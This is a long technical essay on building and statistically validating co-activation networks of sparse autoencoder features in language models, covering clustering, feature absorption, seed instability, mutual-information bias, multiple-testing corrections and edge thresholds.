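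Because the order of visits is random, two runs can give different answers. Iacus and Qi checked for this when they looked for communities among the 16 on/off bits of one encoder. Of the 120 possible pairs, they used the 43 with positive PMI as edges, and they got communities of five, six and five bits with a Q of 0.46. The result was the same across 20 random seeds and when they set γ to 0.75 or 1.25. This check is worth copying, although a graph with 16 nodes is much easier to divide consistently than one with tens of thousands.

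Leiden also puts every feature in exactly one community, which doesn't suit groups that overlap. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes families in which a general "parent" feature fires together with each of several specific "children", while the children rarely fire together. The paper finds these families by building a maximum spanning tree, the set of strongest links that connects the features without forming a loop. It then removes the parents and builds the tree again, so that a feature can belong to more than one family.

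Once the graph is built, its edges still need to be interpreted. Winnicki and colleagues label them automatically by comparing sentences in which both features fire with sentences in which only one does. In their graph, a feature for "yellow" had an edge to one for "national parks", and the sentences in which both fired were mostly about Yellowstone.

### A full example: *Anatomy of Post-Training*

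Bhalla and colleagues give the clearest published method for building a feature network with MI itself. They wanted to predict what a language model would learn from a preference dataset, in which each prompt comes with a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. Training on such data makes the model more likely to write responses like the chosen ones, including in ways that nobody intended. Single SAE features were too narrow to describe these behaviours, so Bhalla and colleagues grouped them first.

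They started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already been trained to follow instructions, and an SAE with about 65,000 features, of which 128 are active on an average token. (They give the layer as 20 in one place and 24 in another, with different training text.) They then took these steps:

1. For each sample of the text used to train the SAE, record whether each feature fired.
2. Compute the MI of every pair of features and divide it by the geometric mean of their entropies.
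3. Keep the top 1% of pairs as weighted edges.
4. Run the Leiden algorithm and drop communities with fewer than four features.

This left 814 clusters. If all 65,536 features were included, keeping the top 1% of pairs gives about 21 million edges, or an average of 655 per feature.

The recipe doesn't specify the length of a sample, which could change the result considerably. With 128 features active per token, the average feature fires on one token in 512. If its firings were scattered at random, it would fire at least once in 4% of 20-token sentences, 63% of 512-token passages and 98% of 2,048-token documents.

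The other is the resolution, γ. At γ = 1, merging two communities raises modularity whenever the edge weight between them exceeds the product of their k values divided by 2W. This threshold can be very low in a graph with 21 million equal edges. For example, two groups of 80 features, each fully connected internally and joined to each other by a single edge, score higher as one community than as two. This size is realistic, since the average size of the 814 clusters is at most about 80 features.

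### What the clusters were used for

Bhalla and colleagues applied the clusters to 259,842 pairs of responses from Dolci, an open preference dataset. They first added up how much each cluster fired across the two responses in a pair, and used these totals to sort the pairs into 512 topics. Since the totals don't depend on which response was chosen, the topics can't have the preferences built into them.

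Next they measured whether each cluster's features appeared more in the chosen or the rejected responses. A feature counted as present in a response if it fired on more than 1% of the tokens. For each pair of responses, they counted the cluster's features that were present only in the chosen response, subtracted the number present only in the rejected one, and divided by the size of the cluster. If the average was higher within a topic than in the rest of the data, the dataset rewarded that cluster's concept on that topic. They kept only clusters with at least ten features, and only effects that had the same direction in both halves of the data.

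One pattern they found is that parts of Dolci reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. When they then trained the model on the dataset, it became less safe on standard tests. More generally, the changes they predicted for the clusters closely matched the changes in the model's responses after training, with an R² of 0.9 (1 would be a perfect linear fit).

That is strong evidence that the audit works, but weaker evidence that these are the right 814 clusters. The check on two halves of the data keeps the clusters fixed and tests only whether the preference effects repeat. The R² compares predicted and actual changes for the same clusters, without a comparison against random groups of the same sizes or a different clustering method. If the difference between chosen and rejected responses predicts how individual features will change, it should also predict the average change in many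 arbitrary groups of features.

Bhalla and colleagues ran a second audit, which grouped features with k-means (a standard clustering method that doesn't use a graph) and reached an R² of only 0.58. The gap can't be attributed to the MI network, because the second audit had the harder task of predicting changes on specific kinds of prompts, many of them rare.

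## Dependence that comes from the dictionary or the text

An edge between a feature for December and one for Christmas could come from the language model, from the way the SAE divided up the model's activations, or from text that mentions the two together. An SAE can also hide dependence that the model has.

### How absorption hides a relation

Every "short" token starts with S. If a model represents both the word and its first letter, the specific concept never appears without the general one. In an SAE with one feature for each, both features would fire on every "short" token.

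Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption* that SAEs tend to learn general features that stay off when certain more specific features are active. Suppose "starts with S" and "the word is 'short'" are directions of length 1, at right angles to each other. If the SAE has a separate feature for each, the word "short" takes two activations of 1, which add up to 2 in the sparsity penalty. The SAE can instead give its "short" feature a direction that combines both concepts and keep the "starts with S" feature off on that word. The reconstruction is still perfect, with a single activation of √2, or about 1.41. Training favours this solution because the penalty is lower, and the general feature comes to mean "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'". Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

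Splitting, as with the base64 features, is simpler. A "starts with S" feature could split into one for capitals and one for lowercase, as Chanin and colleagues found for the letter L.

The table below uses the firing rates from their toy experiment, 25% for the general concept and 5% for the specific one. For the split, the assumed rates are 20% of tokens starting with a lowercase s and 5% with a capital S.

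| Per 1,000 tokens | Separate features | After absorption | After a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fire | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Only "starts with S" (or lowercase) | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Only "short" (or capital) | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Neither fires | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| MI (nats) | 0.073 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Phi | 0.40 | −0.11 | −0.11 |

Absorption moves 50 tokens from the first row to the third. Before absorption, A is active whenever B is; afterward, the two are never active together. MI falls by 84% and phi changes sign. The split into capital and lowercase features gives the same four counts, although those features really do exclude each other, so no score computed from these counts can distinguish absorption from the split.

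When the specific feature is rare, the edge almost disappears. If 5% of tokens start with S and one in 10,000 is "short", absorption reduces MI by a factor of nearly 60, from 0.0003 to 0.000005 nats.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in an SAE for Gemma-2-2b. Its "starts with S" feature fired on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a feature for the word itself fired instead. Ablating the "short" feature strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect was no longer significant when they removed the feature's component along the "starts with S" direction before ablating it. The model was still using the general concept on "short", but a network of these features would show the two features as mutually exclusive. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common in wider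 and sparser dictionaries.

### Mixed and merged concepts

Toy experiments are useful because the researchers choose the concepts and know what the SAE should find. In the experiment above, the SAE recovered all four concepts perfectly when they occurred independently. Absorption appeared only when one concept could not occur without another.

When the dictionary is too small, an SAE feature can mix correlated concepts, even if neither concept requires the other. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single feature on two concepts. The second concept occurred in 20% of inputs that contained the first and 10% of those that didn't. Unless the sparsity penalty was high, the feature for the first concept also included some of the second. With the two percentages swapped, it included a negative amount of the second, and a higher penalty didn't help.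 An SAE with room for both concepts learned them correctly. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2b with 128 to 65,536 features, the mixing was much worse at 4,096 features and below, but it occurred at every size.

An SAE can also mix concepts if it allows too few features to be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used five concepts, of which two were active on average. The first was correlated with each of the other four, which were unrelated to one another. When the SAE allowed only 1.8 active features on average, its features for those four concepts each included part of the first. A network could then link the four features to one another because of that shared part, even though their concepts are unrelated.

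In other cases, related concepts lose their separate features. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculates when a single "fruit" feature gives a lower loss than separate features for apple, banana and pear. (Zhang also calls this absorption, but it is a different process.) Suppose each active feature adds λ to the loss, and describing a fruit only as "fruit" adds an error of α². If k fruits are present, the loss is kλ with separate features and λ + kα² with the shared one. The shared feature gives the lower loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1), which is 2α² for two fruits and 1.25α² for five. Fruits that often appear together are therefore the most likely to merge, and the network then has a single node for them, with no edges between them.

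### How clusters change with dictionary size

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom mapped co-activation in dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer of the same model. They used seven SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 49,152 features, and several for Gemma-2-2b. They counted how often each pair of features fired on the same token and scored the pairs by Jaccard similarity. They then raised the similarity cut-off until the largest connected group had at most 200 features, and treated the remaining groups as clusters.

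Most features had no edges. A small fraction formed clusters, which were fewer and smaller in larger dictionaries, although the share of features in clusters eventually levelled off. The cut-off rule may explain some of this trend, since 200 features are a quarter of the smallest dictionary and only 0.4% of the largest. But pairs that fired together more often than chance predicts also became less common as dictionaries grew, and that comparison doesn't depend on the rule.

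Since the model and layer stayed the same, the change must come from the dictionary. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a small SAE must represent a red circle with one feature for "red" and another for "circle", while a larger one can have a feature for red circles. The edge between "red" and "circle" would then weaken or vanish without any change in the model. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* shows that this splitting of features can, in theory, stop once a dictionary is large enough.

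Clarke and colleagues interpreted some clusters as compositional, meaning that a combination of features represents something that no single feature does. In a Gemma-2-2b cluster for quantities, features for "some of" and "all of" fired together on "most of". The stronger the "some of" feature was relative to the other, the smaller the quantity, from "almost all of" down to "many of". In a GPT-2 cluster for days of the week, seven features identified the day and an eighth fired when the token had no space before it. On its own, the eighth seemed to be another feature for Tuesday.

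Clarke and colleagues read other clusters as signs of ambiguity. Five GPT-2 features covered different uses of "how", as in "how difficult this is" and "how did you meet?". Several of them fired together on phrases such as "how I train you", which could be a question or part of a statement. Clarke and colleagues suggest that features firing together in this way might reveal when a model is uncertain about a meaning.

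Both readings are plausible, but they come from a search for clusters that made sense, without testing whether the model uses the combinations. Some clusters also had odd gaps. One covered number words from "two" to "ten" but not "one", although the dictionary had a feature for it. Clarke and colleagues suspect that absorption is the cause.

### Retraining with another seed

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. SAEs trained from different seeds can learn different features, as the retrained transcoders did. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) counts a feature as shared if a feature in the other SAE closely matches it in both the direction it detects and the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features for a small Pythia model shared 42% of their features. Two with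 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. If shared features were spread evenly over the network, only about 18% of edges for the Pythia model and 9% for Llama would connect two shared features.

Features match more often between smaller dictionaries. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 92% of features in a dictionary of 512, 87% in one of 4,096 and 55% in one of 32,768. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), a dictionary of 15 features reached 93%. But small dictionaries are also the most prone to mixing correlated concepts, so choosing a size can't fix both problems.

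The largest of these comparisons covers 96 SAEs for GPT-2 that differ only in their seed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that about 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. The unstable features fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing them damaged the reconstruction much less. They mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. A network weighted by raw MI would probably give such rare features few edges, but phi and normalised MI could give them more.

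Unstable features may still reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different seeds occupied much the same region of the model's activation space, although their individual directions differed. They reproduced this with 100 artificial concepts, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time, but divided the plane differently in each run. A group of features could therefore reappear in a second network even if none of its members did.

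Matching by direction can also underestimate agreement. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes a feature with counterparts in two other runs. Their cosine similarities to it were only 0.65 and 0.79, yet all three features responded to the same kind of text. Most of the studies above require a similarity of at least 0.7 for a match, so they would have missed the counterpart at 0.65.

Suvorikova and colleagues instead compare how features fire, and let one feature partly match several others. In an idealised case with the firing rates from the absorption example, 80% of the general feature in one dictionary would correspond to the general feature in the other, and 20% to the feature that absorbed it. This comparison could reveal absorption if one of the dictionaries had kept the concepts separate.

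Features that agree between seeds may still be wrong. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, SAEs with the original sparsity penalty, which applies to the sum of activations, were the most stable type, with about 81% stable features. The same penalty produced absorption in the toy experiment, so these SAEs could make the same mistake with every seed.

### Dependence that is already in the text

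Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of a set of Wikipedia passages, then trained a small network to compress and reconstruct these lists, without using a language model. When compressing each list into 200 numbers, the network placed related words close together, with clusters for sports and for names. With 1,000 numbers, it arranged the months in a circle. The circle was already present in the correlations between the words, and "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". Finding such groups in a feature network therefore doesn't show that they required a language model.

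Correlations in the text can also lead models trained with different seeds to arrange their features similarly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares how toy models with different seeds arrange the same set of concepts. The correlation between arrangements was about 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated, and between 0.80 and 0.92 when all the inputs were correlated.

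Text affects SAE features both when researchers train the SAE and when they count co-activations. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) argues that SAEs are organised around the most common short token sequences in their training data. In one SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2, 76% of the features responded to some single token on its own. Edges between such features may mostly reflect which words occur together.

Because the model learned from text, an edge can reflect both patterns in the text and connections the model has learned. A good model should connect December with Christmas because writers do. The text alone could produce this edge, but the model may also have learned the connection.

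### Does an edge show structure in the model?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Each feature corresponds to something that the model represents.
2. The feature fires when the model represents that thing, and only then.
3. The two features are statistically dependent.
4. The text and the SAE are not enough to explain the dependence.

The network itself supports only the third. Absorption contradicts the second, and the fourth needs a comparison with something other than the original network.

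The strongest defence of the first two is that an SAE reconstructs real activations. It computes its features from the model's own state, and a dictionary that had little to do with the model would reconstruct badly. This is a good reason to think that an edge describes the activations in some way, but a weaker reason to think that the nodes are the right ones. In a toy experiment with 50 concepts, where the SAE could use fewer than half as many features as it needed, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared the trained SAE with one built from the correct concepts. The trained SAE had mixed up the concepts, yet its reconstruction error was lower (2.73, against 4.88 for the correct one).

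Good reconstruction doesn't even require a trained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with randomised weights. In many settings, the features were about as easy to describe automatically as those from the trained models, and the reconstructions were similarly good. But features from the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained models covered more varied tokens in later layers. Gerasimov and colleagues found another difference when they trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, where few features were stable across seeds. The defence is therefore most convincing for edges between stable features that respond to more than particular words.

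Researchers can test the remaining doubts by repeating the map with one thing changed:

| Repeat the map with | If the edge disappears | If the edge remains |
|---|---|---|
| Another seed | It may depend on one training run | This type of SAE may produce it every time |
| Another size or type of SAE | It may depend on how the SAE divides concepts | The text may still explain it |
| Another corpus | It may reflect the topics of the first | Both corpora may share the pattern |
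| An untrained model | The model's training probably contributed | The text and the model's architecture may be enough to produce it |

Changing the corpus is the easiest of these tests because the SAE and its features stay the same. The others need a new SAE, so researchers have to match its features to the original ones or compare whole groups of features. They also have to check whether an edge is missing only because one of its features is missing. For the untrained model, Heap and colleagues use a useful version that keeps the trained token embeddings and randomises everything else. An edge that appears only in the fully trained model would then depend on more than what the model has learned about each token separately.

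## How many observations an edge needs

Repeating a map with another seed or corpus is worthwhile only if its edges are more than sampling accidents. In any finite text, some unrelated features look related. MI estimates are especially prone to this because they are too high on average.

### Why estimated MI is too high

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins together 100 times and each lands heads 50 times. The coins are independent, so their true MI is zero, and they should land heads together on about 25 tosses. If they land heads together on 28 tosses, phi is 0.12, and if they do so on 22, phi is −0.12. The estimated MI is 0.0072 nats in both cases. Over many repetitions the errors in phi cancel out, but the errors in MI don't, because MI is never negative and every departure from the expected count increases the estimate.

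The size of the bias follows from the fact that MI is about half of phi squared. For two unrelated on/off features and N independent observations, the estimated phi averages about zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√N, so its square averages about 1/N. The average MI estimate is therefore about 1/(2N), which is 0.005 nats for 100 tosses and 0.0000005 nats for a million tokens.

The bias grows quickly if researchers sort activations into more than two bins. *Ranking by Dependence* (Steck, 2012) gives it as d/(2N), where d = (r − 1)(s − 1) for variables with r and s bins. With ten bins each, d is 81, so a thousand observations of two unrelated neurons would give an average estimated MI of about 0.04 nats, four times the true MI of the common pair of features in the earlier example. In a network that mixed on/off features with finely binned neurons, this bias alone would favour the neurons.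 To correct for it, Steck ranks pairs by √(2N × MI) − √d, which puts weak dependences on the same scale however many bins the variables have.

With enough bins, the estimate stops depending on the data. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) gives an example from small image and data classifiers, where it estimates the MI between an input's class and the exact set of neurons that the input switches on. When there were more than 0.9 distinct sets per input, nearly every input had a set to itself, and the estimate came within 0.004 bits of the highest possible value. The estimate also hardly varied between training runs, so checking its stability would not have revealed the error. Four standard bias corrections failed to fix it: one produced an impossible −2.5 bits, and the other three stayed within 0.07 bits of the maximum.

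### The chi-square law

To judge whether an edge could be an accident, a researcher needs the whole distribution of chance scores as well as their average. For unrelated features, φ divided by its standard deviation of 1/√N roughly follows the standard bell curve. The square of this ratio is N × φ², which is about 2N × MI. Squaring a standard bell-curve variable gives a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so 2N times the estimated MI roughly follows that distribution. With more bins, the distribution has d degrees of freedom.

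Linguists have long used the same quantity to find words that occur together. Moore's *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events* shows that their standard score, G², is exactly 2N times the estimated MI. G² measures the evidence that two words are related at all and grows with the size of the corpus, whereas MI measures how strongly they are related and, apart from the bias, doesn't grow.

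A chi-square variable with one degree of freedom exceeds 3.8 in 5% of cases and 10.8 in 0.1%. With a million independent observations, an MI above 10.8 / 2,000,000, or 0.0000054 nats, is therefore significant at the 0.1% level.

### Three hundred million tests

A dictionary of 24,576 features has about 302 million pairs, so about 302,000 would pass at the 0.1% level even if none were related. That would give each feature about 25 false edges on average.

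The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false edge below 5%, each pair has to pass at 0.05 / 302,000,000, or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which requires a chi-square value of about 41. With a million independent observations, the mutual-information threshold is 41 / 2,000,000, or about 0.00002 nats. The rare pair in the earlier example, at 0.0029 nats, has more than 140 times that value. The correction has little effect on edges between strongly dependent features, but it can remove many real edges between features that are rare or weakly related.

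Moore gives an example where both the uncorrected test and the Bonferroni correction mislead. The data are 500,000 English sentences from the Canadian parliament, each paired with its French translation. If an English word and a French word each occur only once, the probability that they occur in the same sentence pair by chance is 1 in 500,000. There are 391 million such word pairs, so about 780 should coincide by chance, even though each coincidence looks like overwhelming evidence of translation when tested alone. In fact 19,312 pairs coincided, so only about 4% of them were likely to be accidents. A Bonferroni correction would discard all 19,312, because 1 in 500,000 is far above the significance threshold it sets for 391 million tests.

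This comparison of observed with expected numbers estimates the false-discovery rate, the share of accepted edges that are false. Most maps can tolerate a few false edges, so it is often a better target than having none. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it as follows:

1. Compute a p-value for every pair, meaning the probability of a score at least that high if the two features were unrelated.
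2. Sort the pairs from the smallest p-value to the largest.
3. For a target rate of 5%, find the last pair in the list whose p-value is at most 0.05 × its position / the number of pairs.
4. Accept that pair and every pair before it.

If a million of the 302 million pairs pass, the cutoff is a p-value of about 0.00017, equivalent to a chi-square value of about 14. At that cutoff, chance alone would produce about 50,000 edges, which is 5% of the million.

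In Moore's data, about 26% of word pairs with a G² of at least 10 (close to the usual 0.1% significance level) were estimated to be chance associations. For pairs with a G² of at least 22, the estimate was below 1%. These thresholds don't carry over to features, because the share of chance associations depends on how many real ones there are to find. According to *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), the usual ways of validating single SAE features don't control the false-discovery rate either.

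### When one or two coincidences decide

The chi-square law is an approximation for large counts. A common rule is to distrust it when fewer than five coincidences are expected by chance, and pairs of sparse features often fall below that. Two features that each fire on one token in 10,000 will each fire about 1,000 times in 10 million tokens, but the expected number of chance coincidences is only 0.1. Raising that number to five would take 500 million tokens.

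At 0.1 expected coincidences, the score can take only a few separate values:

| Coincidences | True chance of at least this many | 2N × MI | Chance according to the law | N × φ² | Chance according to the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 2.8 | 9.4% | 8.1 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.47% | 8.2 | 0.42% | 36 | 0.0000002% |
| 3 | 0.015% | 14.6 | 0.013% | 84 | practically zero |

Among 302 million unrelated pairs with these firing rates, about 29 million would coincide at least once and 1.4 million at least twice. A test based on phi would be badly wrong for these pairs, because two coincidences nearly reach the Bonferroni cut of 41 and three pass it easily. A test based on MI does much better here, requiring seven coincidences to pass, but it gets worse as features become rarer. For Moore's words that occur only once, the law underestimates the chance of a coincidence by a factor of about 20.

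Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation. It takes the number of times each feature fired and computes the probability of at least the observed number of coincidences if the firings were placed at random. In Moore's experiment it took only 16% longer than the approximate method (67 minutes instead of 57), although people used to consider it too slow for large datasets.

A safeguard that takes less computation is to require a minimum number of co-firings. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* warns that correlations based on fewer than about ten may be spurious. In that paper, 86% of pairs had ten or fewer at 10 million tokens, and at least 96% did at 2 million. Recomputing the correlations with 100 million tokens changed them by only 0.00019 on average, but most correlations were close to zero both before and after, so this average is weak evidence that the few that become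 edges are stable.

A minimum co-occurrence count cannot replace a statistical test. Two unrelated features that each fire on one token in 650 should fire together by chance about 24 times in 10 million tokens, so a minimum of ten would not exclude them.

### Shuffling and bias correction

Researchers can also find out what chance produces by shuffling the data. They keep one feature's activity as it is, put the other's in random order, and compute the score again. Both firing rates stay the same but any dependence disappears. *Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions* (2025), which uses shuffling to test the parts of a different kind of model, computes the p-value as

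p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With 1,000 shuffles, the p-value can't go below about 0.001. Reaching the Bonferroni level for 302 million pairs would take about six billion shuffles of every pair.

Pooling the pairs takes far less computation. A single shuffle of the whole dataset gives 302 million chance scores. If 50,000 of them exceed a cut-off and a million scores from the unshuffled data do, about 5% of the edges above the cut-off are probably due to chance. Rare and common features can have different distributions of chance scores, so making this comparison separately for pairs with similar firing rates is safer.

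Shuffled data can also correct the bias. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* describes a way to do this for brain cells that fire rarely. Researchers shuffle each cell's activity many times, average the resulting scores and subtract that average from the score for the unshuffled data. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) instead uses a formula to subtract the leading term of the bias, and recommends doing so before testing for independence, especially with 200 observations or fewer.

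Bias correction has limited use in a network of on/off features. Subtracting 1/(2N) from every score leaves the ranking of pairs by MI unchanged, so the top 1% would be the same edges. The formula also overcorrects for rare features. With 0.1 expected coincidences, the average bias is only about half of 1/(2N). Correction matters more when researchers compare average scores between corpora of different sizes or between variables with different numbers of bins.

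### Neighbouring tokens are not independent

All of these calculations assume that tokens are independent observations, but they are not. If two features each fire ten times in 10 million tokens and coincide twice, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 4 × 10⁻¹¹, which passes the Bonferroni cut. But if both coincidences are in the same sentence, they are hardly two separate pieces of evidence.

Language models carry a great deal of information from one token to the next. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found that after an SAE feature fired, the model's activations stayed aligned with that feature's direction over later tokens. The alignment lasted longer in natural documents than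 in text assembled from unrelated sentences, and its duration varied widely between features.

Repetition of this kind reduces the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give an equally reliable estimate. Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence*, give a standard formula for correlations, which for long texts is approximately

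effective N = N / [1 + 2 × (r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + r₃s₃ + …)]

r₁ is the correlation between one feature's activity on a token and its activity on the next token, r₂ is the correlation for tokens two apart, and so on. The s values are the same correlations for the other feature. If either feature's firings are independent from token to token, all the products are zero and the effective number of observations equals the number of tokens.

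Suppose instead that both features are rare and fire in runs of about ten tokens. Each feature's correlation with itself is then about 0.9 at one token apart, 0.81 at two and 0.73 at three. The denominator is 1.81 / 0.19, or about 9.5, so 10 million tokens are equivalent to about 1.05 million independent ones.

A test that ignored this would pass about 29% of unrelated pairs at the 0.1% level, because chance values of 2N × MI would be 9.5 times as large as the law predicts. If all 302 million pairs behaved this way, there would be about 86 million false edges instead of 302,000. The Bonferroni cut would still let through about 12 million. Cliff and colleagues found that in brain scans, where activity also changes slowly, a chi-square test of MI at the 5% level gave false positives more than 80% of the time.

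The loss differs from pair to pair, so stricter cut-offs don't solve the problem. A feature for a comma and a feature for a document's topic might fire equally often, but the topic feature would fire in far fewer documents. The formula can't fully solve the problem either, because it assumes that correlations stay the same throughout a text, and Lubana and colleagues found that they change with position.

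### Shuffling and resampling whole documents

Shuffling tokens doesn't help, because it breaks up the runs and makes the chance scores appear to vary less than they do. *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (2017) notes that MI tests based on ordinary shuffling also produce too many false positives when successive observations are related.

Linguists have the same problem when they compare how often a word occurs in two collections of text. *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the name "Matilda". In 409 works of British fiction, male authors used it 408 times and female authors 169 times. A chi-square test puts the probability of such a difference by chance below 0.0001. But the name appeared in only five books, and all 408 uses by men were in one of them. When Lijffijt and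 colleagues resampled whole books instead of words, the probability was 0.78. The activations of a feature that responds to one character's name would be just as concentrated in a few books.

In *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests*, Mildenberger (2023) therefore assigns documents at random to the two collections, recomputes the score and repeats this many times. The scores from these random assignments typically vary much more than the chi-square distribution predicts, particularly for words concentrated in a few documents.

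For pairs of features, the equivalent is to compare one feature's activity in each document with the other feature's activity in a different document. Each feature keeps its runs and its uneven spread over documents, but the two no longer share any text. The matrix product used to build the network can do this for every pair at once. After cutting the tables for two documents to the same length, one multiplies the first table by the second instead of by itself.

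An edge that passes this test can still come from a shared topic, because the shuffle also removes the overlap that arises when two features occur in the same documents. To test for a closer relation, one can shift one feature's activity by a random number of tokens within each document, wrapping the end around to the start. This keeps how often each feature fires in each document and changes only how the two features' activity lines up.

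Resampling measures how much the score depends on which documents happened to be in the corpus. Researchers draw documents at random, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original corpus, and then recompute the score. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the documents on average, so if all the coincidences between two features occur in a single document, they will be missing from about 37% of the resamples. A simple related check is to count the documents in which the two features fire together and apply the minimum to that count instead of the number of tokens.

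A researcher could also treat each document as one observation, but this leaves far fewer observations. Suppose the documents are the 20 chapters of a book, and 10,000 unrelated features each appear in ten of them. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten chapters out of 20, so about 270 of the 50 million pairs of features would appear in exactly the same chapters by chance. No test could distinguish these pairs from real relations. Several passages from one document, such as the blocks that Li and colleagues used, are not fully independent either.

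### A worked sample size

The number of observations an edge needs depends on how often the features fire and how much more often than chance they coincide. Suppose two features each fire on 0.1% of tokens and coincide five times as often as they would by chance. In 8 million independent observations, they would coincide 40 times on average, compared with 8 by chance. The probability of 32 or more coincidences by chance is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, just below the Bonferroni threshold for 302 million pairs. A count that averages 40 reaches 32 about 91% of the time, so 8 million observations give about a 91% chance of finding the edge.

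The same calculation gives these approximate minimums for other cases:

| Coincidences compared with chance | Each fires on 1% | Each fires on 0.1% | Each fires on 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 800,000 | 80 million | 8 billion |
| 5 times | 80,000 | 8 million | 800 million |
| 10 times | 24,000 | 2.4 million | 240 million |
| 50 times | 2,600 | 260,000 | 26 million |

The number of observations needed is inversely proportional to the product of the two firing rates, so making both features ten times rarer multiplies it by 100. The rare pair, which coincides 500 times as often as chance predicts, needs only about 16,000 observations. Using the looser false-discovery cut from the earlier example would reduce the 8 million in the table to about 3.6 million.

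Mutual exclusion is harder to detect, and even complete exclusion takes more data than a fivefold excess of coincidences. If two features each fire on 0.1% of tokens and never fire together, it takes about 22.5 million observations to reject independence at the Bonferroni level.

These figures assume independent observations. If both features fire in runs of about ten tokens, the requirement rises from 8 million tokens to roughly 76 million. With only 10 million tokens, two features that fire in such runs, each on 0.1% of tokens, would have to coincide about 17 times as often as chance predicts for the map to include the edge nine times out of ten. With independent observations, 4.5 times would be enough.

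## Choosing the threshold

With enough text, even a very weak dependence is statistically significant, so researchers also have to decide how strong a dependence must be to count as an edge. That threshold affects how clustered the graph looks, which features are hubs and which communities appear.

### Four rules

| Rule | What it assumes | Edges from shuffled data (24,576 features) |
|---|---|---|
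| Keep every pair above a fixed score | A given score means the same for every pair | Few or none, if the cut-off is high and no feature is very rare |
| Keep a fixed share of pairs, such as the top 1% | The true graph has about that many edges | 3 million |
| Keep a fixed number of neighbours per feature, such as 20 | Every feature has about that many relations | At least 246,000 |
| Keep every pair that passes a significance test | Any real dependence deserves an edge | Almost none, after correction for the number of pairs |

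Much of the research on these rules comes from neuroscience, where networks link brain regions with correlated activity. *Analyzing complex functional brain networks* (2013) found no consensus on the best rule. Masuda, Boyd and colleagues still found none in *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023), and warned that results often depend on the cut-off. Their review is about correlation, but they note that most of its points also hold for mutual information.

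A top-1% rule like the one in *Anatomy of Post-Training* keeps 3 million edges among 24,576 features, an average of 246 per feature, and it would keep just as many from shuffled data. To tell whether the edges in a real graph are due to chance, a researcher therefore has to look at the MI of the weakest edge, not the number of edges. With a million independent observations, 1% of unrelated pairs have an MI above 0.0000033 nats by chance. If the weakest edge in the real graph has an MI of 0.001 nats, chance is not a serious explanation for most of the edges.

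A significance test has the opposite weakness. With enough text, it would link almost every pair of features, because topic and language affect most features and few are exactly independent in real text. For example, two independent features that each fire on 1% of tokens are expected to fire together 100,000 times in a billion tokens. A pair that fires together 102,000 times passes the Bonferroni cut for 302 million pairs, although its phi is only 0.0002. The test works better as a minimum requirement, alongside a separate cut-off for strength.

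A fixed score threshold works only if scores are comparable across all pairs. Normalised MI scores are not fully comparable, because they still depend on firing rate. Keeping a fixed number of neighbours for each feature avoids that problem by ranking each feature's partners separately, but it gives a feature with three real relations as many edges as one with three hundred.

### What density changes by itself

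Density is the share of node pairs that are joined by an edge. It affects most other measurements of a graph, including two that researchers often report. The clustering coefficient is the probability that two neighbours of a node are also neighbours of each other. The average path length is the number of edges on the shortest route between two nodes, averaged over all pairs. The table shows both for graphs of 24,576 nodes with edges placed at random.

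| Density | Edges per node | Clustering coefficient | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25 | 0.001 | 3.5 |
| 1% | 246 | 0.01 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 2,458 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

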